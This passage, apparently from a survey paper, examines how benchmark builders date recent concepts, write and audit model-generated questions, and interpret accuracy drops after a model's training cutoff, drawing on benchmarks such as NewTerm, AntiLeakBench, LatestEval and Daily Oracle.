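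Phrases made of ordinary words are especially hard to date. One of the paper's examples is "The sunset is beautiful, isn't it?", which can hint at the end of a relationship or of a phase of life. A search for the sentence would return many results in which people are just admiring a sunset. To date the meaning, a builder would have to find the earliest text that uses the sentence that way.

Zheng, Ritter and Xu (2024), in *NEO-BENCH*, combined several common methods of collecting neologisms, which they define as new word forms. Using more than one method should reduce the influence of any single dictionary's editors or website's users. They also paired sentences containing a neologism with nearly identical sentences that used an existing word instead. Many of these neologisms therefore seem to be new names for familiar ideas, since an existing word can replace them. Such neologisms are suitable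 for studying how models handle unfamiliar words, but they give weaker protection against leakage if a benchmark is meant to test reasoning about something the model has never read about.

### Changed facts and new entities

Wikidata supplies dates for individual facts. It stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Lionel Messi, member of sports team, Inter Miami). Wu and colleagues gather all facts with the same subject and relation and sort them by start time. If the object changes after the tested model's cutoff, as it did when Messi moved to Inter Miami, they take the new fact as a candidate.

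The object may also change twice and return to its original value, as when a player leaves a club after the model's cutoff and rejoins it a year later. The model's old answer would then be correct again, so Wu and colleagues keep a new fact only if it differs from the old one. As they describe it, that rule would not exclude a player's return to a club he had left before joining his most recent one. Cristiano Ronaldo, for example, moved in August 2021 from Juventus to Manchester United, where he had played until 2009. The training data of a model with an early 2021 cutoff would not include the transfer, but it would include thousands of articles that call him a Manchester United player. A stricter rule would compare the new object with every earlier one.

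Wu and colleagues call their questions "strictly contamination-free" because the new facts begin after the cutoff, but a fact can be reported before it officially begins, as the Biden–Xi meeting was. Messi said publicly on 7 June 2023 that he would join Inter Miami, and the club announced the signing on 15 July. The training data of a model with a 30 June cutoff could include hundreds of articles about the move, although a start time in July would make the fact look new. Elections, company mergers and appointments have the same problem, since a winner or a new chief executive often takes office months after the news is reported. For these facts the builder needs the date of the first report, which Wikidata's start time does not record.

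*Propagating Knowledge Updates to LMs Through Distillation* (2023), a study of how to teach models new facts, likewise chose entities that originated on or after 1 January 2022, so that they would not be in the training data of GPT-3.5, the generator in some experiments. Generation from memory has the opposite requirement, since the generator's training data must cover the entity.

One example sentence in the study is about toll revenue from the Padma Bridge in Bangladesh, six days after it opened in 2022. A model trained on data up to 2021 could not have known the toll figures, but it could have known a good deal about the bridge, which had been under construction since 2014. The study allows some overlap of this kind because a model can still learn more about an entity that appeared in its training data. A builder who wants to rule out leakage has to be stricter and check when people first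 wrote about the bridge. Each question also needs its own check, since one about the first week's tolls could be safe even though the model may already know about the river the bridge crosses.

### Newly published texts

A builder can also collect new documents instead of looking for new concepts. For *LatestEval*, Li, Guerin and Lin (2023) gathered 2,150 research papers from the preprint site arXiv, 525 articles from the front page of the BBC's website and 951 readme files (introductory manuals) from software projects on GitHub, all from 1 to 8 July 2023. They discarded readme files of under 100 words and used only the opening section of each paper, to keep the texts short enough for the models of the time. They obtained 6,899 questions from 500 texts per source.

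A week of ordinary publishing was therefore enough for a large test, and the builders could repeat the process every week. However, a new document can contain old information, like the article about boiling an egg, and the risk differs among the three sources. A news report probably describes something that happened that week. The introduction to a research paper largely explains earlier work. A programmer can upload a project to GitHub years after writing it, or copy most of its manual from another project.

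The mix of questions makes this problem more serious. The largest group in LatestEval, 2,715 of the 6,899, asks a model to explain terms that appear in the texts, and almost all of these questions come from papers and readme files. Li and colleagues chose their question types by studying what people ask a chatbot about research papers. One person asked what the accelerated failure time model is. Statisticians have used that method for decades, so a language model could explain it without having seen the new paper. LatestEval also removes the definition from the passage, which makes prior knowledge even more useful. Using new text still prevents a model from reciting the exact passage, but the model may already know the subject.

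Li and colleagues checked for memorisation by measuring perplexity, which is low when a model predicts a text well and often unusually low when the model has memorised it. In a preliminary comparison, the models predicted an older collection of Wikipedia articles, widely used in training, much better than Wikipedia text written after the models' release. The models showed negligible signs of memorising LatestEval.

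This check can miss leakage, as results from neuroscience papers show. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024) introduces BrainBench, a test based on papers published in 2023, and checks for leakage with a version of perplexity that adjusts for how easily a text can be compressed. This measure correctly flagged the Gettysburg Address, which models have probably read many times. But for some models, the researchers knew exactly which texts were in the training data, and scores for papers in that data overlapped heavily with scores for papers outside it. They suspect that models store a paper as general patterns because it seldom appears more than once in training. High perplexity can therefore support the claim that a model cannot recite a text, but it cannot show that the model never saw the text or learned from it.

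Builders can search for new concepts more directly in a large dated archive. *AstroMLab 5* (2025) extracted concepts from about 400,000 astrophysics papers and counted a concept as having emerged once five papers had discussed it. It found that 190 concepts emerged from 2015 to 2025, but only seven in 2023, four in 2024 and two in 2025. Part of the decline comes from the method, since recent concepts have had less time to reach five papers. The program that groups similar concepts may also put a new concept in an older group. A benchmark builder needs concepts from the last year or two, the years for which the list has the fewest. The threshold also dates every concept late, because four papers may already have described it.

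Ma and Nyarko look for new meanings without requiring a fixed word or phrase. In *Identifying Emerging Concepts in Large Corpora* (2025), they convert each sentence into a point on a two-dimensional map, so that sentences with similar meanings lie close together. They divide the map into 160,000 cells and count the sentences in each cell for every period. For a cell (i, j), they then calculate

D(i, j) = max(0, k · M_later(i, j) − max M_earlier(i, j)).

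Here M_later is the count in a later period and max M_earlier is the highest count in any earlier comparison period. The factor k adjusts for the different numbers of sentences. A cluster of cells with high values of D marks a region where counts were low and then rose. The program then links clusters from successive periods to separate lasting concepts from short-lived noise. Ma and Nyarko applied the method to US Senate speeches from 1941 to 2015, where it identified topics such as the Second World War's Burma campaign.

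This approach could help filter out old ideas that have new names. Sentences about mpox should land near earlier sentences about monkeypox, so the subtraction would remove them. But it measures novelty only within one archive. A topic may be new in the Senate years after newspapers first covered it, so a builder would need a comparison archive that resembles the tested model's training data. Waiting to see whether a concept lasts also leaves less time before new models learn it.

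Ma and Nyarko also explain why nobody can fully validate such a list. Experts might disagree on whether the attack on Pearl Harbor and the Pacific battles of the Second World War are one concept or separate ones. A concept's date depends on that decision. When a war is already in the model's training data, battles from its third year count as new only if the builder treats each battle as its own concept rather than as part of the war.

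### How much delay to allow for

All the dated records in this section can be late. Let *d* be the recorded date and L = d − c its delay behind the concept's first public appearance. The condition *T* < *c* then becomes

d − T > L.

In words, the gap between the model's cutoff and the recorded date has to be longer than the delay. The likely delay depends on the type of record:

| Record | Used by | What may come before the recorded date |
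|---|---|---|
| Dictionary update | *NewTerm* | Years of use, or centuries for an old sense |
| Urban Dictionary entry | Mei and colleagues | Use on other sites, for weeks or years |
| Start time in Wikidata | Wu and colleagues | Rumours and announcements, often weeks or months earlier |
| Publication of a text | Li and colleagues | Drafts, and all earlier writing on the subject |

The periods in the table are rough, since none of these benchmarks measured the delay for its own concepts, but they suggest that no single margin suits every record. Four months might cover most football transfers but would be too short for a word that entered a dictionary five years after it was first used. For dictionary terms, a builder would do better to use the date of the earliest quotation as *c*.

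A builder can test whether the margin between a model's training cutoff and the benchmark's source material is long enough by repeating the tests on only the later material. *ResearchBench* (2025), a benchmark of scientific discovery built from papers published in 2024, does this with the papers that appeared after July. For GPT-4o, which has a stated cutoff of October 2023, this extends the margin from about two months to nine. The later papers also appeared after GPT-4o's release in May 2024, and *ResearchBench* used the earliest available versions of such commercial models. The results on the later papers were very close to those on the full set, so training data from just after the stated cutoff is unlikely to have inflated the scores, although preprints of some later papers could still have been public before the release.

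The BrainBench study tested for this preprint problem. A journal article from January 2023 is more likely than one from October to have had a preprint online before a model's training ended. If preprints had helped, models should have scored higher on articles from early in the year, and they did not. The test would miss preprints that helped equally throughout the year, but it requires only publication dates and scores.

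If a model's training data is public, a builder can search it for the concept. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026), which tests models on the rules of invented languages, searched several large training corpora for pieces of those rules. It tested OLMo partly because that model's training data is open, so others can look for related material later. For a recent concept, the search should include earlier names, the names of the people and organisations involved, and a few phrases from the definition. A match shows that the recorded date is too late or that the concept is older than it seemed. Finding no match is weaker evidence that the concept is new, because a search misses rewordings.

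## How questions about the concepts are written and their answers checked

Each dated concept needs a question with exactly one right answer. If a language model writes both the question and the answer key, an error in the key lowers the score of a model that answers correctly. *NewTerm* documents the writing and checking in unusual detail, so one of its items makes a good example.

### From a definition to a question

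GPT-4 receives a new term with its definition and writes two sentences joined by "As an effect" or "This happened because". For "Juggers", which refers to shirt sleeves being uncomfortably short, it wrote that online shopping had made Juggers more common and, as an effect, that consumers wanted better size guides for judging sleeve lengths. A program splits the text at the joining phrase. The first part becomes the question and the second the right answer.

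The wrong answers come from related terms. GPT-4 lists synonyms, antonyms, terms that cover only part of the meaning, and guesses based on the spelling. A program removes those that are too similar and keeps five, which for "Juggers" were "too small", "shirt", "drapers", "need bigger" and "joggers". GPT-4 then puts each one into the first sentence in place of "Juggers" and completes the text again. In the "too small" version, people return more products because of poor fit. In the "joggers" version, people start to prefer comfort to style. Each completion makes sense for its own term and serves as a wrong answer for "Juggers".

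They chose this indirect method because language models are poor at writing text that is wrong but still closely related to the question. Models asked directly for wrong answers tend to write options that have little to do with the term, which a tested model can reject without knowing what the term means. With the indirect method, GPT-4 only has to write sensible sentences, and the results stay on topic.

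The drawback is that a sentence written for a related term may also fit the new one. For example, people whose shirts have short sleeves also return them. When the builders examined 50 items of this type step by step, they found 12% of the questions misused the new term. Among the valid questions, 27% of the options meant to be wrong were reasonable answers.

A benchmark builder with a full article can instead specify the error in each wrong option. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) uses Gemini 3 Flash to write five-option questions from BBC articles published the same day. Each of the four wrong options contains a different kind of error, such as a negated statement, a claim attributed to the wrong person or a number that is slightly off. The article directly contradicts an option with the wrong number, while the one-line definition of "Juggers" doesn't rule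 out returned shirts.

### The other two tasks

*NewTerm* also has fill-in-the-blank questions. One, about goods at a flea market, has the options "Spokely", "Cokely", "Wokely" and "Worthy". The answer is "Wokely", which means "of little worth", but Llama 3 70B chose "Worthy". In some questions the right answer is a related term, so a model cannot score well just by choosing the newest word.

The third task is to judge whether a sentence makes sense. A "tall relative" is an influential patron, so an uncle who uses his influence to help someone's career is a correct example. For the false version, the builders did ask GPT-4 directly for something wrong, and it rewrote the sentence so that the uncle uses his height to reach high shelves. This worked comparatively well, with human annotators' answers matching the key 84% of the time, against 81% for the fill-in-the-blank questions and 77% for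 cause and effect. This is probably because a false sentence only has to conflict with the definition, while a wrong option also has to be clearly worse than the right one.

### Filtering the questions

GPT-4 next answers its own multiple-choice questions, given the definition, and may select more than one option. If it doesn't select the intended answer, the builders drop the question. If it selects a wrong option, they drop that option. They also drop any question left with fewer than the four options the format requires. For "Juggers", GPT-4 selected both the option about size guides and the one about returned products, so the one about returned products was dropped. Only one of two similar options about struggling shops was kept, which left four. For the third task, GPT-4 rates how plausible each sentence is from 0 to 10.

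This left 900 questions for each of the two yearly editions. The same version of GPT-4 wrote and filtered the questions, so it could misread a definition while writing a question and repeat the mistake while checking it.

Three people then answered all 1,800 questions with the definitions in view. Two were crowd workers, and the third was a master's student in language processing, who also reviewed disputed questions and made the final decision. The builders kept only the questions whose final human answer matched the answer key, which left 1,459 (81.06%).

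They measured agreement among the three annotators with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ).

P is the share of annotator pairs that agree, averaged over the questions, and Pₑ is the share expected by chance, given how often annotators use each answer. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The annotators reached 0.70, which would correspond to 85% actual agreement if chance alone produced 50%.

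Kappa measures how much annotators agree, but they can agree on a wrong answer. The annotators in this check could read the questions in translation, and the builders warned them that the new terms might make the translations inaccurate. The annotators also spent only about 30 seconds on each question.

About 1,045 of the three annotators' 5,400 answers conflicted with the answer key. In 51% of these conflicts, the annotator found no acceptable option or disagreed with a true-or-false key. In 27%, the annotator preferred a different option, and in 22%, the annotator accepted several options. When the builders used Claude 2.1 to generate the questions instead, only 76% passed the human check. The difference came mainly from the cause-and-effect questions, which take the most steps to write.

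### Whether the human check is optional

*NewTerm* concludes that others can omit the human check. It compares the scores of 15 models on all 900 questions from the 2022 edition with their scores on the 744 that people had accepted. The average difference was 1.59 percentage points, and the paper reports that the models' ranking did not change.

In the published scores, the models' ranking on the accepted questions differs from their ranking on the full set in three small ways. Without definitions, Llama 3 8B scores below Claude 2.1 on the accepted questions but above it on the full set. With definitions, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 70B swap places, as do Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet. The models in each pair are less than half a point apart on the accepted questions, so the ranking is still very stable.

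However, the two sets share 744 questions, so the scores could not differ by much. A stable ranking also doesn't require a correct answer key, because errors that help or harm all models about equally leave their order unchanged. When given definitions, the GPT-4 version that wrote the questions matched the key on 98.6% of the full set, although people had rejected 17% of it. It therefore received credit for at least 140 of the 156 rejected questions. The key may be right on some of these, since the annotators worked quickly, but a score this high mostly shows that GPT-4 repeats the answers it gave when it wrote the questions.

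The rejected questions also affect the benchmark's main result, the accuracy models lose when they don't know a new term. On the accepted questions, average accuracy falls from 87.1% with definitions to 57.7% without them, a loss of 29.5 points. With the rejected questions included, the loss is only 26.4 points. Someone measuring the effect of new terms therefore needs the human check, though someone who only wants to know which of two very different models is better could probably omit it.

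A second example comes from *YourBench* (2025), a tool that turns documents into test questions. Its developers used Wikipedia pages to recreate seven subjects from MMLU, a benchmark of school and professional knowledge, and tested eight models. The models ranked in the same order by average score as they did on the original. But across the 56 combinations of model and subject, the rank correlation between old and new scores was only 0.30, partly because the difficulty of the subjects had changed.

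On the new social science questions, the small and large versions of Qwen2.5 scored 50.6% and 52.1%, compared with 87.6% and 91.0% on the original questions. The developers describe the new questions as harder. But ambiguous questions or wrong answer keys could also keep every strong model's score near 50%, and ranking the models by average score isn't enough to tell these explanations apart.

### Questions that no model writes

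In AntiLeakBench, the benchmark of changed Wikidata facts, Wu and colleagues use question templates instead of generated text. Each type of fact, such as which sports team a person belongs to, has its own template, and a program fills in the name. The program then searches the history of the relevant Wikipedia article for a version saved after the change, and accepts it only if the summary mentions both the person and the new team, under any of their recorded names.

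The program can also write questions that link several facts. To answer "Who coaches Lionel Messi's team?", a model has to find the team in one article and the coach in another. Testers can make either kind of question harder by adding three, five or seven irrelevant articles.

Models answer in their own words or choose from four options. When the question is which team Messi plays for, the options are Inter Miami, Paris Saint-Germain, "Prime Minister of Romania" and "Unknown". Paris Saint-Germain is a good wrong option because it is the outdated answer. "Prime Minister of Romania" is a random answer from another question, and a model can reject it without reading anything.

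Questions that link several facts have two random options and no outdated one, which makes them far too easy as multiple-choice questions. With only the relevant articles supplied, Llama 2 13B chose the right option for 97.5% of the linked questions, compared with 82.1% of the single-fact questions, which were supposed to be easier. When it had to write the answer, it gave an exact match for only 13.3% of the linked questions. Strict marking explains some of the gap between the two formats, but the multiple-choice version does little to test whether a model can connect two articles.

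Three graduate students checked 100 single-fact questions and 100 linked ones. They judged whether the articles contained enough information and whether the answer was right:

| Judged correct (%) | Single fact | Linked facts |
|---|---|---|
| Articles sufficient | 97.3 | 98.7 |
| Answer right | 96.7 | 97.3 |

These figures are well above the 81% for *NewTerm*, and templates probably account for much of the difference. But the students also had a less strict check, because approving a plausible answer they could already see is easier than answering the question independently, as the annotators for *NewTerm* had to do. Templates restrict a benchmark to simple facts, so they can't produce a question like the one about Juggers, where a model has to work out what follows from a definition.

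Wu and colleagues did not use Fleiss' kappa because nearly all the students' judgements were positive, which can make kappa low even when people almost always agree. For example, in an audit in *BenchBench* (2026), which compares language models as benchmark writers, two people checked 146 model-written questions for fatal flaws. They agreed on 97.3% of the questions, but Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa, was only 0.32. Five questions had a fatal flaw according to at least one person, and the published figures imply that the two people agreed on only one of these and disagreed on the other four.

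For their own check, Wu and colleagues report agreement between 0.97 and 0.99 on Gwet's AC1, which makes a smaller correction for chance when one answer dominates. This confirms that the students rarely disagreed, but it doesn't show whether they would have found the same faulty questions.

### Error rates in other audits

Several other teams have had people check samples of model-written questions. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) did this for *OKBench*, for which GPT-4.1 wrote questions from the previous day's news. *Healthy LLMs?* (2025) reports a similar check for its test of knowledge of UK public health guidance. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) reports one for a system that writes questions about future events and later determines the answers. An earlier audit of this kind covered LatestEval, the benchmark built from a week of new texts.

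| Audit | Questions checked | Problems found |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, LatestEval | 783 | 4.5% unfaithful to the source; 5.7% unanswerable; 2.1% with the answer left in the text |
| Li and colleagues, OKBench | 200 | 8% unclear; 34% unclear or answerable from older knowledge |
| *YourBench* | 2,000 | About 15% invalid |
| *Healthy LLMs?* | 800 | 5.5% ambiguous or invalid |
| *BenchBench* | 146 | 3.4% with a fatal flaw |
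| *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* | 100 | 3 unanswerable; 4 with a wrong answer |

The teams counted different faults, so the table can't be used to rank the methods. It also describes questions that had already passed some automatic checks, and first drafts have more faults. *DisastQA* (2026), a benchmark on disaster management, reports factual errors in 15–20% of model-written drafts, ambiguous wording in 10–15%, and weak wrong options in about a quarter of the multiple-choice drafts. People rewrote 35% of the multiple-choice questions and at least 80% of the model answers to open questions.

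The OKBench audit is the most relevant to recent concepts because four doctoral students checked whether each question required the day's news. "When was George Foreman born?" came from a March 2025 news article but did not require it, since the boxer's birth date had been public for decades. The number of questions each student rejected as outdated ranged from 4 to 26, so Li and colleagues treat clarity as the main measure of quality. That is reasonable for a general news quiz, but a benchmark meant to exclude old knowledge also needs questions that depend on recent news.

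The tested models' scores suggest that the problem is real. Without the articles, GPT-4o answered 60% of OKBench's March 2025 questions correctly, while random guessing among four options would give 25%. The model probably answered some questions from older knowledge and others by eliminating implausible options. In the Foreman question, for example, a model could rule out two of the four dates because they were after 2000 and he had been a heavyweight champion in the 1970s.

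A second group checked OKBench's answers. Its four members each read several articles and answered 25 questions before seeing the key, and all 100 answers matched it. They then judged whether the article supported the key exactly, and said it did in 88 cases. The other 12 judgements all came from one person, who later explained that the date of a passage had caused confusion. The matching answers support the team's view that the keys were right, although choosing the best of four options is easier than confirming every detail of an answer.

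For *YourBench*, 26 models wrote questions from documents published after 1 March 2025, and three people rated each question in a sample. The share of valid questions varied considerably by model, reaching 96% for o3-mini. But o3-mini's questions were also among the least varied and often covered routine points, so a builder who chose a model only for its share of valid questions could end up with a dull test.

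In the public health benchmark, the most common fault was an option marked wrong that was as good as the intended answer. *Healthy LLMs?* estimates that such questions limit a perfect model to a score of about 97%, because it would have to guess between the two. This matters most when comparing strong models, because a difference as small as that between 97% and 98% might be due entirely to a few ambiguous questions, unlike one between 70% and 80%.

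### What each check can catch

The simplest checks cover only the form of a question. In the BBC news benchmark, a program confirms that each question has five options and retries if the generator's output is unreadable. *YourBench* also makes the generator quote the passages that support its answer. A program scores each quotation by how closely it matches the document, averages the scores and keeps the question only if the average is above 0.85. This removes invented quotations but not real ones that fail to support the answer, and people still found about 15% of the remaining questions invalid.

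Comparing the answer with the source catches more errors. One paper used in LatestEval mentioned applications "from city mapping to forest management", and GPT-4 added self-driving cars in its answer. Li and colleagues found the addition by reading the passage. Their 190 summary questions had no such errors, probably because a program had copied the answers from the texts. The 309 terminology questions, for which GPT-4 extracted the definitions, had 18 such errors.

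Checking an answer against its source can't reveal errors in the source. In *MisleadQA* (2026), a benchmark of how models handle misleading text, 149 of 150 questions passed a human audit. The annotators assumed that the underlying facts were correct, so the result shows that the texts matched the intended design but not that the answers were true. Early reports about recent events often contain mistakes, and a question written on the first day may keep a casualty figure that the newspaper later corrects.

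Agreement between models can reveal errors without a source, and it works best for choosing which questions people should check. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) had people review the 237 facts for which four leading models all failed at least one question, and they removed 43. They found only three errors among 50 further facts that three of the four models got wrong. The method also works on questions written by people. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reviewed statistics questions that at most one model had answered correctly and found two wrong answers in the official key to a high-school exam with 25 multiple-choice questions.

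For recent concepts, this check needs to include the definition with each question. Without it, all the models may fail because the concept is new to them, and the builder would have to review almost every question. When the models can see the definition, a question they all fail is more likely to have a wrong answer key. But models that learned from similar text can also make the same mistake and all agree with a wrong key, and the check would not flag that question.

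Expert reviewers can catch errors that the source and the models share, if they have enough time and know the subject. The forecasting team's expert needed an average of 13 minutes to determine each answer, even with AI assistance. At that rate, checking all 1,499 of the team's questions would take about 325 hours. The expert also found questions whose named source did not publish the required data, which a reviewer could easily miss without trying to look up the answer.

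Teams therefore usually review a sample. For *EpiQAL* (2026), a benchmark on epidemiology, three computer science doctoral students with biomedical training scored 120 questions, and a professor of biostatistics and epidemiology scored 30. The paper acknowledges that this does not validate every answer. A small sample gives only a rough estimate of the error rate. The forecasting team found three unanswerable questions in its sample of 100, which is consistent with a true rate of about 1% to 8%.

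A benchmark builder with limited time could have experts review the questions on which models disagree with the answer key, plus a random sample of the rest. The experts should find more errors per hour among the disagreements. The builder needs the random sample to estimate how many errors remain where the models and the key agree.

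## Scores on material from before and after the cutoff

Once a benchmark's items have reliable dates, testers can look for signs of leakage by comparing a model's accuracy on items from before and after its knowledge cutoff. Many researchers read a drop in accuracy on the later items, called post-cutoff decay, as a sign that the earlier items had leaked. The comparison requires only dates and scores, so outsiders can make it for any commercial model. Most published examples used models from 2023 and 2024 that developers have since replaced. Those scores provide little information about current models, but they show how much a drop can prove.

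### Whether the drop follows the cutoff

One model's drop is hard to interpret because the later items may simply be harder. Comparing two models with different cutoffs removes part of this problem. Suppose period 1 lies before both cutoffs, while period 2 lies after the older model's cutoff but before the newer model's. If O₁ and O₂ are the older model's accuracy in the two periods, and N₁ and N₂ the newer model's, then

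D = (N₂ − N₁) − (O₂ − O₁).

Any change in difficulty that affects both models equally cancels out. A positive D means the newer model's score fell less, or rose more, than the older model's on material from the period that only the newer model's training data covered.

A benchmark called Daily Oracle has enough dated questions for this calculation. Dai, Teehan and Ren (2025), in *Are LLMs Prescient?*, had language models write about 31,500 questions from news articles published between January 2020 and December 2024. The tested models answered from memory. Their accuracy on the four-option questions, in per cent, was as follows:

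| Model | Stated cutoff | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Apr 2024 | 76.9 | 77.7 | 74.3 | 69.4 | 61.8 |
| GPT-4 | Apr 2023 | 70.6 | 70.6 | 66.8 | 56.4 | 51.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | Sept 2021 | 50.3 | 50.4 | 44.4 | 41.5 | 43.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | Mar 2023 | 52.4 | 54.2 | 50.7 | 47.9 | 47.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B | July 2024 | 47.9 | 50.7 | 46.8 | 45.2 | 43.3 |

The scores changed as we would expect if the cutoff affects them. From 2022 to 2023, GPT-4's score fell by 10.4 points and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's by 5.0. Most of 2023 came after GPT-4's cutoff and all of it came before Claude's, so D, the difference between the two drops, is about 5.5 points. From 2021 to 2022, when both models' training data still covered the news, D is only 0.5. In 2024, when the news passed Claude's cutoff, Claude's score fell further than GPT-4's.

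The true-or-false questions, which come from the same articles, don't show it. GPT-4's accuracy on these barely changed between 2022 and 2023, while Claude's fell by 3.7 points, which makes D negative. GPT-4's largest fall came a year earlier, before its cutoff. Refusals also make the scores harder to interpret, because Dai and colleagues counted them as wrong answers. Two models from the French company Mistral refused so often that they scored below the 50% expected from guessing.

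Scores also fell before the cutoff, which the cutoff can't explain. Gemma 2 2B, for example, lost 5.5 points on the four-option questions between 2021 and 2023. Dai and colleagues noticed that every model began to decline faster around September 2021, regardless of its cutoff. They suggest this is because training corpora contain more text from before that date and many websites began blocking crawlers after ChatGPT appeared. The questions may also have changed. GPT-4 wrote the ones based on articles up to September 2024, and early versions of GPT-4 had a cutoff of September 2021, so it may have written different wrong options for later events.

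A wrong cutoff date blurs the comparison further. Let *g* be the true gap in accuracy between items a model has learned about and items it has not. Suppose that a share *p* of the "after" items is in the training data after all, and that the model learned too little about a share *q* of the "before" items. The measured gap is then

(1 − p − q) · g.

If the true gap were 10 points, with *p* = 0.2 and *q* = 0.3, testers would see a gap of only 5. Both errors are common, since training data can run past the stated cutoff and models know little about the months just before it. Some models have no stated cutoff. For NEO-BENCH, the benchmark of new words, Zheng and colleagues had to estimate the cutoff of Mistral's model because the company does not publish details of its training data.

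### Missing knowledge and leaked questions

Even a drop that closely follows the cutoff may be unrelated to leaked test items, as AntiLeakBench, the benchmark of changed Wikidata facts, illustrates. Wu and colleagues tested 12 models. Five, with cutoffs mostly around September 2022, answered questions about facts that changed during 2022. The other seven, with cutoffs mostly around the end of 2023, answered questions about changes from May 2023 to August 2024. Most models' scores fell after their cutoffs. Vicuna's began to fall near September 2022, and GPT-4o mini's held steady until October 2023 and then declined. Since no model answered questions from both periods, D cannot be calculated.

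Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination inflated the scores on the earlier facts, but the models cannot have memorised the test questions. The benchmark's facts run to August 2024, so its builders finished writing the questions after the models' training data ended. The models could have learned the facts themselves from ordinary news and encyclopedia articles. Training data from 2022 would include Messi's move to Paris but not his later move to Inter Miami, so a model trained on it would score lower on the later move even if nobody had ever published a test question about football.

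A drop in scores on facts from after the cutoff shows that the model lacks the new knowledge. It doesn't show that earlier test items leaked, because the same drop would appear with or without a leak. Whether the older knowledge counts as contamination depends on what the test measures. In a current affairs quiz, knowing which club Messi plays for is the ability being tested. AntiLeakBench measures reading, since each question comes with an article that contains the answer. A model that already knows the club can answer correctly without reading the article, so scores on questions from before the cutoff may well be inflated as a measure of reading.

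The models' wrong answers suggest a second cause for the drop. Mistral Nemo, a 12-billion-parameter model, chose the correct option 91.0% of the time at the start of its test period and 85.5% at the end, while its share of outdated answers rose from 6.4% to 13.3%. The correct answer was in the article each time, so the model was increasingly answering from its training data instead of the article. This older knowledge raises scores on facts from before the cutoff but lowers them on later facts. The drop combines both effects, so a tester who attributes all of it to inflated scores before the cutoff will overestimate the inflation.

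Dai and colleagues found something similar when they gave models the article each Daily Oracle question came from. Accuracy approached 90%, but for most models it still declined over the years. They attribute the remaining decline to the models' outdated representations of the world. Missing facts can explain little of it, since the answer was always available.

Without the article, a model has to forecast the answer to a question about an event after its cutoff. One Daily Oracle question asks which of four players would go on the injured list before a New York Mets game on 29 May 2024. A model trained on June's sports pages can draw the answer from its training data, while one trained only on data up to 2023 has to predict it, which is harder whether or not anything leaked. Other questions are easier to predict. GPT-4 answered 52% of the 2024 questions correctly, about twice the rate expected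 from guessing, although its training data ended before any of the events. Dai and colleagues think the wrong options, which a language model wrote, may often have been less plausible than the correct ones.

### New words

*NewTerm* measures missing knowledge directly by comparing accuracy on questions with and without definitions. Across both yearly editions, accuracy was 25.6 points lower on average without the definitions. Changes in difficulty over time cannot explain this gap, because it does not come from comparing older material with newer material. The gap was no smaller for larger models (26.9 points) than for smaller ones (25.1), so greater general ability did not make up for an unfamiliar word.

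The effect of the cutoff itself was much smaller. *NewTerm* compares an early GPT-4 and an early Claude model with later versions. Without definitions, the later versions scored 3.6 points higher on the 2022 terms and 0.1 higher on the 2023 terms, while their scores with definitions rose by 0.7. More recent training data therefore seems to have helped only with the older terms. The later GPT-4's score on the 2023 terms fell slightly, even though its December 2023 cutoff covers most of the period in which dictionaries added them.

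A model with a later cutoff has not necessarily learned every word used before that date. *NewTerm* estimates which terms a model learned by checking whether its guess at the meaning is closer to the dictionary definition than an older version's guess. By this rough measure, the GPT models had learned 67 of the terms from 2022, the Llama models 38 and the Claude models 36, with little overlap among the three lists.

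Models can also make mistakes with new words they know. Zheng and colleagues collected 100 English sentences that each contain a new word and had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three commercial services translate them into Chinese. Between 34% and 47% of the translations were correct. When a common word replaced the new one, the figure rose to between 67% and 73%. One system translated "doomscrolling", the habit of reading bad news online for too long, as something like "doom rolling".

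In three other tests, GPT-4 had shown that it knew the new word in 64 of these sentences, but it translated only 53% of those sentences correctly. When it had failed several of the tests for a word, it translated 31% of the sentences correctly. Knowing the word clearly helped, but the remaining errors show that missing knowledge does not explain the whole translation gap. Words from before 2020 also lowered translation quality, although text about them was more likely to be in the training data.

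Models with later cutoffs did better on NEO-BENCH's other tasks. Four older models, including GPT-J and T5, scored 27 points lower than the newer ones on fill-in-the-blank questions and 48 points lower on definitions. Zheng and colleagues point out that the newer models also had better training methods and more resources, so the later cutoffs cannot explain the whole difference.

Their perplexity results are more informative because they follow each model over time. They filled each blank with the new word and with 5,000 common words, then ranked these by how well the model predicted the resulting text. For the older models, new words fell sharply in the ranking between 2019 and 2021. The newer models predicted words from 2020 comparatively well and later ones poorly, as their later cutoffs would suggest. However, about half of the words from that period were Covid-19 terms that had since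 become ordinary vocabulary, which makes 2020 an unusually easy year.

More recent models still have large gaps in their vocabulary. In *CNeo-Bench*, Zhao, Miao and colleagues (2026) asked 18 models to define 4,759 Chinese neologisms, mostly internet slang, collected up to January 2026. Kimi-K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, defined 67.7% correctly, and GPT-5.1 defined 50.9%. Zhao and colleagues did not divide the expressions by date, so we can't tell from these scores how many were new to each model. Many were certainly old, such as "886", which sounds roughly like "bye-bye" in Mandarin and has been chat slang for many years. DeepSeek-V3 came out about a year before GPT-5.1 but scored higher, at 53.8%. The amount of Chinese internet text in the training data probably affected these scores more than how recent the data was.

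### Changes in difficulty

The two editions of *NewTerm* show how much difficulty can change from one year to the next. The terms in both editions reached the dictionaries after the training cutoff of the June 2023 version of GPT-4, which scored 66.6% on the 2022 edition and 76.1% on the 2023 edition. When given definitions, it scored about 99% on both, so the later terms were evidently easier to work out from their spelling or context. Claude 2.1, whose early 2023 cutoff falls close to the boundary between the editions, improved from 54.7% to 62.7%. Leakage would be expected to cause a drop after the cutoff, and this eight-point rise could have hidden a substantial one.

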